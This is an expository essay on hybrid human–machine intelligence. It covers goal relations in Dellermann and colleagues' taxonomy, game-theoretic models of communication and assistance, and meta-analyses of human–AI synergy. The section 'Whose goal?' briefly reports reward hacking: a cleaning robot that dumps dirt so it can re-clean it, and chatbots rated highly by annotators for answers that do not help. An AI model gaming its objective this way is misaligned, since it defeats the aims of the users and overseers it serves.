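# How common, adversarial and independent goals shape the design of hybrid human–machine systems

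## What hybrid intelligence means and where the idea came from

Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence to get better results than either could alone, with each learning from the other. Possible examples include a doctor who reads scans with the help of a program, and a crowd of strangers who are each paid a small amount to identify what is in a photograph so that a program can learn to do the same.

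Dellermann, Calma and colleagues (2021), in *The Future of Human-AI Collaboration*, present a taxonomy, or systematic classification, of the choices involved in designing a hybrid human–machine system. The first version of the paper appeared at a conference in Hawaii in January 2019. One design choice is how the person's goals relate to the machine's. They may have common goals, so that the same outcomes count as success for both, or adversarial goals, so that one side's gain is the other's loss. Their goals may also be independent, so that neither side's success depends on the other's unless a designer links them. The paper covers these relations in one short paragraph and does not discuss how each affects the rest of a design.

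### A few terms

Machine learning is the practice of getting a program to improve at a task through experience, whereas in older methods a programmer wrote out the rules. The experience is mostly training data, a collection of examples. In supervised learning, each example has a label, which is the answer a person has given for it, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. The program receives pairs (x, y), where x is the photograph and y is the label, and searches for a function that turns each x into the right y. If the possible answers form a fixed list of categories, that function is called a classifier. How good a classifier is depends on how well it labels photographs that were not in its training data.

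The program also needs a measure of how well it is doing, called the objective. Engineers build or train a machine to make this quantity as large or as small as possible. For a classifier, it might be the number of wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards and punishments for its actions instead of from labeled examples, it is the total reward. When writers on hybrid intelligence speak of a machine's goal, they can only mean an objective of this kind. People choose the objective, so whether it matches the user's aims depends on how they design the system.

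### From symbiosis to helpers

The idea of hybrid intelligence is much older than the name. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960), an American psychologist who had turned to computing, took an example from biology. The fig tree depends on one insect for pollination, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped that people and computers would become as tightly coupled, and that together they would think in ways no brain had alone.

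Licklider's evidence came from studying his own work. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tracked what he did in the hours he regarded as work and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, then saw what he needed to know within seconds. He admitted that the sample was inadequate and hoped that he was not typical, but he still used it to propose that machines do the clerical part of thinking.

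Under this division of labour, people set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. Licklider qualified this with "at least in the early years", but he gave the machine no aims of its own, so he did not discuss in his paper whether human and machine aims agree. He also excluded one kind of system that later writers include. In some large control systems of the 1950s, operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate. Licklider thought they were there more to help than to be helped, and he called these systems semi-automatic, not symbiotic. A crowd worker (someone recruited online for small tasks) who labels pictures for a classifier is in much the same position as those operators.

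He also did not think the partnership would last, because he expected machines to eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He cited a US Air Force study group's guess that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he wrote that the fifteen might be 10 or 500.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of this literature, contrasts Licklider with Douglas Engelbart, an engineer whose 1962 report treated the computer as part of a system that a person controls. According to Tong, Licklider wanted a colleague and Engelbart wanted a tool, and designers have been divided between those aims ever since. The contrast is useful but slightly too simple. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary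 status" in diagnosis and pattern matching. Tong is more reliable on vocabulary. Some authors use "augmented" and "symbiotic" intelligence interchangeably, while others warn readers not to confuse hybrid intelligence with symbiotic intelligence.

Licklider envisioned computers relieving people of drudgery, but Ece Kamar, a researcher at Microsoft, described people making up for the failings of computers. In *Directions in Hybrid Intelligence*, Kamar (2016) considered systems that make mistakes when they run without human assistance, and asked when they should call for a person. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Hybrid Intelligence and the Future of Work*, Kamar (2016) denied that the self-driving cars of the day were artificial intelligence systems, because they relied on a driver to watch and correct them. The corrections then served as data for improving the car.

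CrowdSynth, a project that Kamar describes, shows how a system can decide whether to ask people for help. It was tested on Galaxy Zoo, a science project in which volunteers classify images of objects in the sky. Machine vision had computed 453 features of each image. From past data, CrowdSynth learned how accurate the automatic analysis was likely to be and how accurate each volunteer was. It then weighed the long-run value of one more opinion against the effort of getting it, and stopped asking when the effort outweighed the value. It matched the best accuracy of the original project with 47 per cent of the volunteers.

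This design treats a person as a resource with a price. But Kamar observed that human helpers, unlike processors, come without a specification and have different motivations. A volunteer may care about astronomy, while a paid worker may care about how the pay is structured. In a live experiment on Galaxy Zoo, researchers used a model to predict when volunteers would leave, and at that moment sent them a message about how helpful their contributions were. The volunteers did significantly more work. For the longer term, Kamar wanted machines to treat people as partners, as in a half-automated car whose driver takes part in the driving without waiting to be asked.

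### The definition and its three conditions

In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) describe how AI and humans can each help the other. AI can be in the loop of human intelligence, as when a program processes a patient's scans and a physician decides. Human intelligence can be in the loop of AI, as when people label data for training. They define hybrid intelligence, which goes further, as the ability to achieve complex goals by combining human and artificial intelligence, reaching better results than either could separately and continuously improving as each learns from the other. The taxonomy uses nearly the same words, and both papers divide the definition into three conditions.

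The work must be collective, which means that what each party does depends on what the other does. It does not mean that they want the same thing. Both papers state that the goals need not always be aligned, and both offer the case of people who teach a machine adversarial play in games. (The example is slippery. Someone who coaches a game program may want it to win as much as its builders do, and the conflict is then with whoever plays against it later.)

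The results must be superior. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) gives this a formal shape for tasks that have a correct answer. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's own answer, A the machine's, and F the final answer of the two together. The requirement is then

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

If a person and a machine together do better than the person alone but not better than the machine alone, that is augmentation. If they do better than either alone, that is synergy. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time, a machine 90 per cent, and the two together 85 per cent. This is augmentation, because the machine has made the person more accurate, but the machine alone would be more accurate still. Dellermann and colleagues require synergy, which is not the usual outcome. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning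 is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, start from a review of 74 studies in which, on average, the combination did worse than the better party alone.

Finally, both sides must keep learning. Dellermann and colleagues say that the measure of a hybrid system must include the improvement of each member as well as the joint result. In experiments, people have seldom had much chance to improve. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 studies and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study was a single session with no practice, and the median number of trials was 30.

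The main example of the whole definition is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It learned from experts' moves, and experts then learned from the moves it played.

### How Dellermann and colleagues built the taxonomy

The method came from earlier work in information systems. The researcher first decides what the classification is for, in this case the design of hybrid intelligence systems, and sets conditions for stopping. The researcher then works in rounds, alternating between concepts and cases, until a round adds nothing new. In three rounds, Dellermann and colleagues drafted dimensions from existing theory, revised them against real applications, and revised them again after reading more widely in the literature.

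For the literature review, they searched five databases between April and June 2018 for terms such as "human-in-the-loop", "machine teaching" and "hybrid intelligence". The search returned 2,505 hits. Three researchers independently screened titles, abstracts and keywords and kept 85 articles. They left out expert systems and older decision-support systems, reasoning that these either do not keep learning or do not use machine learning at all.

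The seven applications were Teachable Machine (which lets anyone train a small image classifier), Cindicator (asset management), vencortex (finance for start-ups), Cobi (conference timetables), Stitch Fix (clothing), Microsoft's Custom Decision Service, and AlphaGo. Two of the authors, Dellermann and Calma, worked at vencortex, which does not discredit the classification. The sample is small, however, and the paper acknowledges that it leans towards decision problems. A later taxonomy, *Disentangling Human-AI Hybrids*, uses a sample of 101.

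The result has four groups of dimensions, which divide into 16 sub-dimensions and 50 categories.

| Group | Sub-dimensions |
|---|---|
| Task characteristics | type of task; **goals**; shared data representation; timing in the machine-learning process |
| Learning paradigm | who gains (human, machine or both); how the machine learns; how the human learns |
| Human–AI interaction | form of teaching; explicit or implicit teaching; expertise required; amount of human input; aggregation of input; incentives |
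| AI–human interaction | when the machine asks for input; feedback to the human; interpretability |

Goals are thus near the top, among the features of the task. Each of the three categories has one example. The example of common goals is a recommender system such as Netflix's, which learns how a user decides and offers suggestions. The example of adversarial goals is IBM's Watson, which was built to beat human players at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. The example of independent goals is people who train image classifiers and have no part in the end solution. Neither Netflix nor Watson is among the seven applications. Teachable Machine does involve an image classifier, but the person who trains it is also its user. The examples for this dimension therefore come from outside the sample, which lends them little support.

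Several other rows of the table seem likely to depend on the goals, most clearly incentives. The taxonomy lists money for crowd workers and a more personal service for users who give a recommender more input. A worker with no interest in the classifier needs to be paid, while a film viewer may accept better suggestions instead. Explicit and implicit teaching seem to divide in a similar way, since a labeller teaches explicitly by answering and a viewer teaches implicitly by watching. However, Dellermann and colleagues treat every dimension as separate and leave the links between them to future research.

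Their successors may not have taken up the goals at all. *Hybrid Intelligence in Action* (Ciftci, Stahmann and Janiesch, 2025), a taxonomy from the 2025 European Conference on Information Systems, emphasises interaction, control and the capabilities that each side can contribute. Its abstract does not mention a goals dimension, although the full taxonomy may still include one.

### Rival definitions

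Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, agree with Dellermann and colleagues that combining people and machines should achieve goals that neither could reach alone. They add that the purpose is to augment human intellect, not replace it. They picture mixed teams that pursue shared goals. In one example, a remedial teacher, a therapist and a small robot plan lessons together for a child with learning difficulties. In another, a chemist's software assistant searches dozens of databases and reports that an earlier trial of the compound failed. Their agenda asks for systems that are collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable. It also asks for reciprocity between people and machines, which ordinary human-in-the-loop learning does not provide. A quiz machine built to defeat people would fit this agenda poorly, but the agenda leaves some room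 for conflicts of interest, since it includes negotiation among its early examples of successful collaboration.

Prakash and Mathewson (2020), in *Conceptualization and Framework of Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, by contrast, define hybrid systems broadly, as those that draw on both human and machine intelligence at any point in their development or use. This excludes only two kinds of system: human computation, in which people do all the thinking and the software only passes messages, and self-sufficient AI, which is developed and used without human help. They could find no example of the second kind. An ordinary cat classifier counts as hybrid because people collected its pictures and designed and debugged the model. To organize this wide class, they place systems on a spectrum according to how closely the human and machine parts are coupled and which of them dominates. The cat classifier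 is far toward the loosely coupled, machine-dominated end.

Prakash and Mathewson argue that the learning condition in the 2019 definition excludes too much. Teachable Machine fails it, they say, because the user learns nothing new by teaching the model. This objection is awkward for Dellermann and colleagues, because Teachable Machine is one of the seven cases from which they built their taxonomy. But it may not be decisive, since someone who trains a classifier, sees it go wrong and chooses better examples has arguably learned something about how it works. Prakash and Mathewson themselves cite a similar program, Crayons, whose output influenced what its users did next. Their own definition also has a weakness. It doesn't require superior results, so a system that does worse than either of its parts still counts as hybrid.

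More recently, Baum and Laux (2026) moved the boundary again in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They separate complementary from hybrid intelligence by asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means. A radiologist who reviews a mammogram after a program has flagged likely abnormalities could have done so, which makes the two complementary. A surgeon who sees structures beneath the tissue through an augmented-reality display could not, because the display makes up part of what the surgeon perceives, and this makes the intelligence hybrid. The difference is a matter of degree and can build up slowly. Baum and Laux also count as hybrid a hospital doctor whose sense of danger has been reshaped by years with a warning system, even when the doctor overrules it. Their test does not depend on goals or better results. Dellermann and colleagues present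 a physician who uses a scan-reading program as the machine's teammate, but by this test the two would probably be only complementary.

### Examples that seem to fail the definition

Of the taxonomy's three examples, the recommender comes closest to meeting the 2019 definition. The service learns from what the viewer picks, and the viewer finds films that a search alone might have missed. Watson's quiz match could not produce a superior joint result, because one side's win is the other's defeat.

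A defender might reply that a single match is too short a test, because people learn over time from machines that beat them, as Go players did from AlphaGo. That would meet the learning condition, but it does less to show superior results. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, points out that augmentation can be measured directly by testing players before and after they study with a machine. But a claim of synergy also needs a score for the machine, and the machine has no natural score on the player's learning.

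The people who train image classifiers are even harder to fit into the idea of hybrid intelligence. They could have labelled the images without the classifier, and they may never see the finished version or learn from it. Only the machine improves. Dellermann and colleagues carefully distinguished hybrid intelligence from this plain human-in-the-loop arrangement, yet it is the example of independent goals in the taxonomy of hybrid intelligence systems.

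## How to tell common, adversarial and independent goals apart

Dellermann and colleagues give an example of each goal relation but no test for deciding which one a new system has. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a test. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one side, and the test compares the two sides' payoffs across all possible outcomes.

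Let u_P(o) be the person's payoff from an outcome o, and u_M(o) the machine's, which is simply its objective. Then:

- Goals are common if u_P(o) = u_M(o) for every outcome.
- Goals are adversarial if u_P(o) + u_M(o) = 0 for every outcome.
- Goals are independent if u_P(o) stays the same whether the machine succeeds or fails. It may still vary with other things, such as the person's pay and effort.

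A person's enjoyment and a machine's score have no natural common unit, so "equal" means equal once someone has chosen suitable scales.

The third definition considers only success, not actions. A labeller on flat pay earns the same however bad the classifier turns out to be, yet the classifier depends entirely on what the labeller does. Johnson and Johnson (2009), in *An Educational Psychology Success Story*, trace a very similar three-way division to Morton Deutsch, who in 1949 asked whether people's chances of reaching their goals rise together, move in opposite directions or are unconnected. They reserve "independence" for cases where neither person's actions affect the other's goal. When A depends on B but B does not depend on A, as in labelling, they call the relationship social dependence.

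### Mixed motives

Most situations fit none of the three definitions exactly. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games along a line from pure common interest to pure conflicting interest. Games between the two ends have mixed motives, which means the players' interests sometimes agree and sometimes clash. If two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with a third player, because two of the three can usually gain by siding against the other. But this is a count of possible games, and engineers do not choose among them at random. A rough keyword search in the same paper found that machine-learning papers cite work on pure conflict far more often than economics papers do.

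Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show how to separate the common and adversarial parts of a game that mixes them. Any two-player game splits in exactly one way into a team game, in which both players receive the same amount, and a contest, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome pays the players a and b, the team game gives each player (a + b)/2, and the contest gives (a − b)/2 to the first player and takes it from the second. In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach and an airport. When the first chooses the beach and the second the airport, they earn $600 and $80. The team game gives each vendor $340, and the contest moves $260 from the second vendor to the first.

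Suppose that, in the labeller's case, a correct classification is worth 1 to the machine and 0 to the person. By the same arithmetic, the team part gives each of them ½, and the contest part takes ½ from the person and gives it to the machine, so the person's two parts cancel. Independent goals then look like an even mixture of agreement and conflict, even though the person has no stake at all. A line from agreement to conflict therefore has no obvious place for them.

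### One picture, three relations

Suppose a person can see whether a picture shows a cat and a machine cannot. The person reports "cat" or "no cat", and the machine then guesses. Half the pictures show cats. The machine's payoff is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, so without a report it would average 0.5.

If the goals are common, the person also gets 1 for a right guess. If the person tells the truth and the machine follows the report, both score 1. Neither could do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4*) states that when communication is costless, as it is here, a fully truthful equilibrium exists whenever the two sides have common interests. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium too, in which the reports are uninformative, so the machine is right to ignore them, and the person therefore has no reason to make them informative.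 A reversed code, with "no cat" for every cat, would also work perfectly if the machine knew about it. Common goals therefore make a perfect score possible, but the two sides still have to agree on what the reports mean.

When the goals are adversarial, the person loses 1 whenever the machine is right. If the reports were mostly true, the machine would follow them and the person would gain by lying. If they were mostly false, the machine would guess the opposite and the person would gain by telling the truth. The only stable strategy is to be equally likely to report "cat" whether or not there is a cat. The reports then carry no information, and the machine scores 0.5.

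The exact definition of pure conflict matters when predicting whether the two sides will communicate. Dafoe and colleagues define it as a situation in which one side's payoff falls whenever the other's rises, and they conclude that neither side has an incentive to communicate. Wolitzky proves a narrower result, that reports are worthless when the payoffs sum to zero. This result does not carry over to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite orders, since their gains and losses may differ in size. For common interests, a weaker condition is enough, because telling the truth remains an equilibrium as long as both sides rank the possible actions the same way.

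With independent goals, the person receives flat pay, and looking at the picture takes effort worth 0.1. Looking doesn't raise the pay, so the person answers without looking, and the machine's accuracy is again 0.5. A designer could not tell this indifferent reporter from the hostile one by accuracy alone.

Boredom has a cheap remedy, however. Suppose the designer pays a bonus of 1 for a right answer but checks only a quarter of the answers. Someone who looks earns 0.25 on average, or 0.15 after the effort. Someone who guesses earns 0.125. Looking adds 0.125 to the expected bonus and costs 0.1, so the person looks, reports the truth, and the machine scores 1. In general, with a bonus B, a checking rate q and a looking cost c, the person looks if

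qB/2 > c.

The bonus in the example is only just enough to make looking worthwhile. If the designer checked fewer than one answer in five, the person would go back to guessing. With common goals, looking raises the person's own payoff from 0.5 to 1, so it is worthwhile at any cost below 0.5. The bonus gives the person a quarter of the incentive to look that a common goal would.

If looking took no effort, a labeller on flat pay might answer truthfully, but only because they had no reason to prefer one answer over another. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust, because any slight private preference could determine the answer instead. A labeller might favour the nearer button. A slight dislike of lying would favour the truth, and so might an interest in the subject, like that of some Galaxy Zoo volunteers. But if looking takes effort, the preference for truth has to be strong enough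 to outweigh that effort. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies this more realistic situation, in which the person reporting must first acquire the information.

### How much truth survives a partial conflict

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of communication under mixed motives. As an example in a hybrid system, suppose a patient tells a triage program how severe a pain is, and the program decides how urgently to arrange treatment. The true severity t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The program's payoff is −(y − t)², where y is the urgency it chooses, so it should set y equal to t. The patient wants slightly more urgency than that and has a payoff of −(y − t − b)², where b is the bias. The program knows b but not t.

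Complete honesty cannot last. If the program believed every report, a patient with severity t would report t + b and get exactly the urgency that the patient prefers. But a vaguer report can survive. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version, in which the patient says only "low" or "high", depending on whether the severity is below or above a threshold t₁. On hearing "low" the program picks the middle of the lower range, t₁/2, and on hearing "high" it picks (1 + t₁)/2. A patient exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between the two, which requires t₁ + b to lie halfway between them. This gives

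t₁ = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3 and the program sets the urgency at 0.15 or 0.65. Its average squared error falls from about 0.083 with no report to about 0.031. As the bias grows, the threshold falls until it reaches zero at b = ¼, and from there on the patient can convey nothing. A smaller bias allows finer reports. Below 1/12, for instance, the patient can credibly distinguish three levels. Crawford and Sobel show that equilibrium reports in their model can only take this form of ranges, and that they become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

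The patient also suffers from the distrust. With squared losses, the patient's expected loss equals the program's plus b², so both would prefer more precise reports.

The model's results may be too pessimistic for machines, because the model assumes that the receiver cannot commit in advance to a rule for responding to messages. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible when the receiver can commit. A designer can often fix a program's rule and publish it. But a program that keeps retraining on what patients report is closer to the receiver in the model.

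The machine may also have the information. Wolitzky describes a seller who knows what each of two goods is worth to a buyer and profits equally from selling either. The seller can therefore truthfully report which good is better, whereas the buyer would learn nothing from "you should buy", which the seller would say regardless. If the two values and the buyer's benefit from not buying are all equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, reporting which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. A shopping assistant could help customers in this way even if its objective ignored their welfare.

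### A common goal that only the person knows

In the cat example, the machine's builders correctly guess what the person wants, but builders often don't know this. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as what is now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot receive identical payoffs, which depend on a quantity θ that only the person can observe. The robot has to infer θ from what the person does.

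In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would interpret two staples as a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. At the best equilibrium, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

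Even when goals are common, people's ordinary behaviour may not be the best evidence of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to expect experienced users to teach the machine by choosing demonstrations that inform it over those that would serve them best at that moment. A machine that treats every action as a direct expression of preference will misinterpret these users.

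Sharing a payoff does not by itself make a machine helpful. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help build houses in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. The builder and the assistant both gained a point for each correct block and lost one for each mistake, but only the builder knew which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to build. A standard reinforcement-learning method produced assistants that did almost nothing, probably because most of the blocks they placed early in training were wrong. Its best version built about 7 per cent of the house. An assistant trained with AssistanceZero, which learns to predict the goal separately from choosing actions, built 27 per cent and cut a simulated builder's actions from about 200 to 158. It also saved real players a significant number of actions. The method extends AlphaZero, a successor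 to AlphaGo, and so applies a technique developed for beating opponents to helping a partner.

There are also theoretical limits on how well a person and a machine can do together, even when they have no conflict of interest. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated games in which the person's preference can change each round. Every action both earns a reward and serves as a signal. Even with only ten possible preferences and five actions on each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. Their algorithms guarantee, in the long run, about 63 per cent of the reward that the best fixed pair would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This is a worst case, and real human–machine pairs may do much better.

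### Whose goal?

So far, the machine's payoff has been its coded objective. But people design and use the machine, and the relation between goals can depend on whose goals are compared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. Its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The owner and the designer both want a clean floor, so their goals are common. But the owner's goal and the coded objective diverge once the robot finds this strategy.

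Dafoe and colleagues observe that a person and a machine have pure common interest once the machine's preferences are what the person intends. On this view, designers have to achieve common goals rather than assume them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that designers fail at this only because they lack information, since anyone who could write down the correct reward would program it in. This seems right for a designer who only wants to serve the user, but a company that runs a service has its own interests and may knowingly choose an objective that departs from the user's.

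An annotator's judgment can also differ from a user's needs. Developers often train chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that annotators can mistake an unhelpful answer for a helpful one and rate it highly. The machine has then succeeded by the annotator's rating even though it failed by the user's standard.

The following table compares three people's goals first with the coded objective and then with the aim of whoever operates the machine.

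| Person | Relation to the coded objective | Relation to the operator's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer of a film service | Common if the objective is the viewer's enjoyment; mixed if it is viewing time | Mixed: both gain from good films, but the viewer also wants a low price |
| Contestant against a quiz machine | Adversarial | Mixed: both may want an exciting match, but only one can win it |
| Labeller on flat pay | Independent | Mixed: the operator wants careful work for little money |

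None of the operator's relations is purely common, adversarial or independent. The taxonomy's three examples fall into three separate classes only if the machine's goal means its coded objective. Even then, the film service's class depends on which objective the engineers chose. Someone who trains a classifier for personal use, as with Teachable Machine, has a common goal with it, even though they do the same work as the labeller.

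### Four design questions

The goal relation affects at least four decisions that a designer has to make.

The three kinds of goals differ in what the machine can learn from people. A partner has reason to demonstrate the task, correct the machine and answer truthfully. The machine can't rely on what an opponent says, but it can learn from the opponent's moves, because a player who wants to win has to make good ones. People with no stake in the result make only as much effort as the designer has given them reason to make.

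*What should each side reveal?* Partners with a common goal usually gain by showing what they want and what they have understood. Adversaries may help the other side if they reveal anything that makes their next move easier to predict. When goals are independent, as with a labeller and a designer, the labeller needs to know that checks occur, because a bonus can't motivate someone who doesn't know about it, but should not know which answers the designer will check.

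The three kinds of goals differ in what counts as success. With common goals, success is the joint result. In a zero-sum contest, the two payoffs always add up to zero, so a joint score is useless and the designer has to measure one side against the other. With independent goals, success has two separate measures, such as the classifier's accuracy and the labeller's hourly earnings, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

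Typical failures differ with the participants' goals. Partners misunderstand each other, and opponents exploit each other's weaknesses. People with mixed motives exaggerate, as the patient does. Labellers with no stake grow careless, which is hard to detect because a careless answer can look like an honest mistake about a difficult picture.

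## When people and machines with a common goal do better together than alone

If a doctor and a scan-reading program both succeed when the diagnosis is right, they can be scored by how often it is right. This shared score allows augmentation and synergy to be measured. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, the survey of chess research, calculates augmentation as the pair's score minus the person's score alone, and synergy as the pair's score minus the higher of the person's and the machine's scores alone.

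The scores must all measure success at the same goal, so this method does not suit a quiz contest or a labeller on flat pay. Even in a laboratory, the common goal is partly an assumption, because a participant may mainly want to finish and go home.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. The experiments may measure accuracy, speed or the quality of an essay, so the analyst first converts each result to a common unit. The usual one in this field is Hedges' g:

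g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S.

M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' average scores, and S is their standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. If 20 doctors with AI average 78 per cent on a test and 20 without it average 70, with a standard deviation of 16 points, the difference is half a standard deviation. J is about 0.98, so g is 0.49, by convention a medium-sized effect. With a standard deviation of 8, the same eight-point difference would give a g of 0.98, so g cannot be converted directly into a number of correct diagnoses.

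Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Berger and colleagues later re-examined this review.

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so the results might have been different for chatbots and image generators. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, tested this on an almost entirely new set of studies, all of generative AI. They had AI agents search the literature, judge which papers qualified and extract the numbers. From 15,495 records, the agents kept 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence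 interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone. On those, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

The second result is based on 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the first, and those 54 may be unusual. When the researchers removed eight outliers, the loss shrank to −0.20. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. More than 90 per cent of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments, not chance, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular hospital or office. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which full papers to include.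 They included only peer-reviewed work, which lags the newest models.

The averages combine tasks that people do better with tasks that machines do better, and the results for the two differ greatly. In the 2024 review, pairs gained when the person alone was better than the AI alone (g = 0.46) and lost when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for different tasks. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. When identifying fake hotel reviews, the corresponding figures were 55, 73 and 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems they reviewed.

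A stronger AI gives the person more help but is harder for the pair to outperform. The extra help would explain why, in the 2026 data, augmentation was larger when the AI was the stronger of the two. Augmentation and synergy were both larger when people and AI handled different parts of a task instead of both answering the whole question. The 2024 review found only three experiments that divided tasks this way. It also found a small gain on creative tasks, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and recommended generative AI for such tasks as a promising place to look for synergy. The 2026 data, which cover only generative AI, still show an average loss, although they include many decision tasks.

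Crowd workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, possibly because their goals were less closely aligned with the experimenter's. Someone paid by the task may prefer speed to accuracy. The data are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each factor separately, did not correct for the number of tests, and warn that the factors overlap. In the 2024 review, the type of participant had made no significant difference.

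### Eight ways a joint decision can turn out

Averages show how often pairs fall short but not where they go wrong. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi sort decisions into eight "reliance patterns" by whether the person's first answer, the machine's answer and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 101, for instance, the person was right, the machine was wrong, and the person kept their answer. The table gives the number of decisions in each pattern for two medical studies.

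| Pattern | What happened | Colorectal endoscopy | ECG reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | All three answers wrong | 1,126 | 168 |
| 001 | Both wrong at first, final answer right | 245 | 1 |
| 010 | Person wrongly overruled the machine | 251 | 102 |
| 011 | Machine corrected the person | 827 | 71 |
| 100 | Machine misled the person | 540 | 12 |
| 101 | Person corrected the machine | 954 | 71 |
| 110 | Both right at first, final answer wrong | 173 | 0 |
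| 111 | All three answers right | 6,464 | 415 |

The pair gains on the machine whenever the final answer is right and the machine's was wrong (001 and 101), and it loses ground in the reverse cases (010 and 110). The comparison with the person works the same way. If each pattern's code stands for its count, then

pair's right answers − machine's right answers = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)

pair's right answers − person's right answers = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001).

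Synergy exists exactly when both lines are positive. The first bracket in the top line is positive when people who overrule the machine are right more often than wrong, which Campagner and colleagues call human correction. The first bracket in the bottom line is positive when people who switch to the machine's answer are right more often than wrong, which is algorithmic correction.

The last bracket is the same in both lines and covers cases where the person and the machine initially agreed. If the pair always keeps an agreed answer, the bracket is zero, and synergy requires only human correction and algorithmic correction. If the pair sometimes abandons agreed answers, the two kinds of correction are still enough as long as abandoning them corrects at least as many answers as it makes wrong. If the machine is more accurate than the person and the pair keeps agreed answers, human correction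 alone guarantees synergy, because a pair that beats the machine must also beat the person.

The two studies show that these theorems locate a failure precisely. But they do not predict whether a doctor will recognise a machine's mistake, and nobody can fill in the table until the right answers are known.

In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips, first alone and then with the output of a real AI tool. The endoscopists alone were right 77 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 80 per cent. Human correction did more good than harm, with 954 good overrulings and 251 bad ones. So did algorithmic correction, with 827 good changes and 540 bad ones. Where the endoscopist and the AI had first agreed, later changes corrected 245 wrong answers and spoiled 173 right ones. Together, they therefore gave 775 more right answers than the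 AI alone and 359 more than the endoscopists alone. Part of this gain may have little to do with the AI, because it was wrong in the 245 corrected cases and the endoscopists may simply have benefited from seeing the clip again. Even without any changes to agreed answers, however, the pair would have given 287 more right answers than the endoscopists alone.

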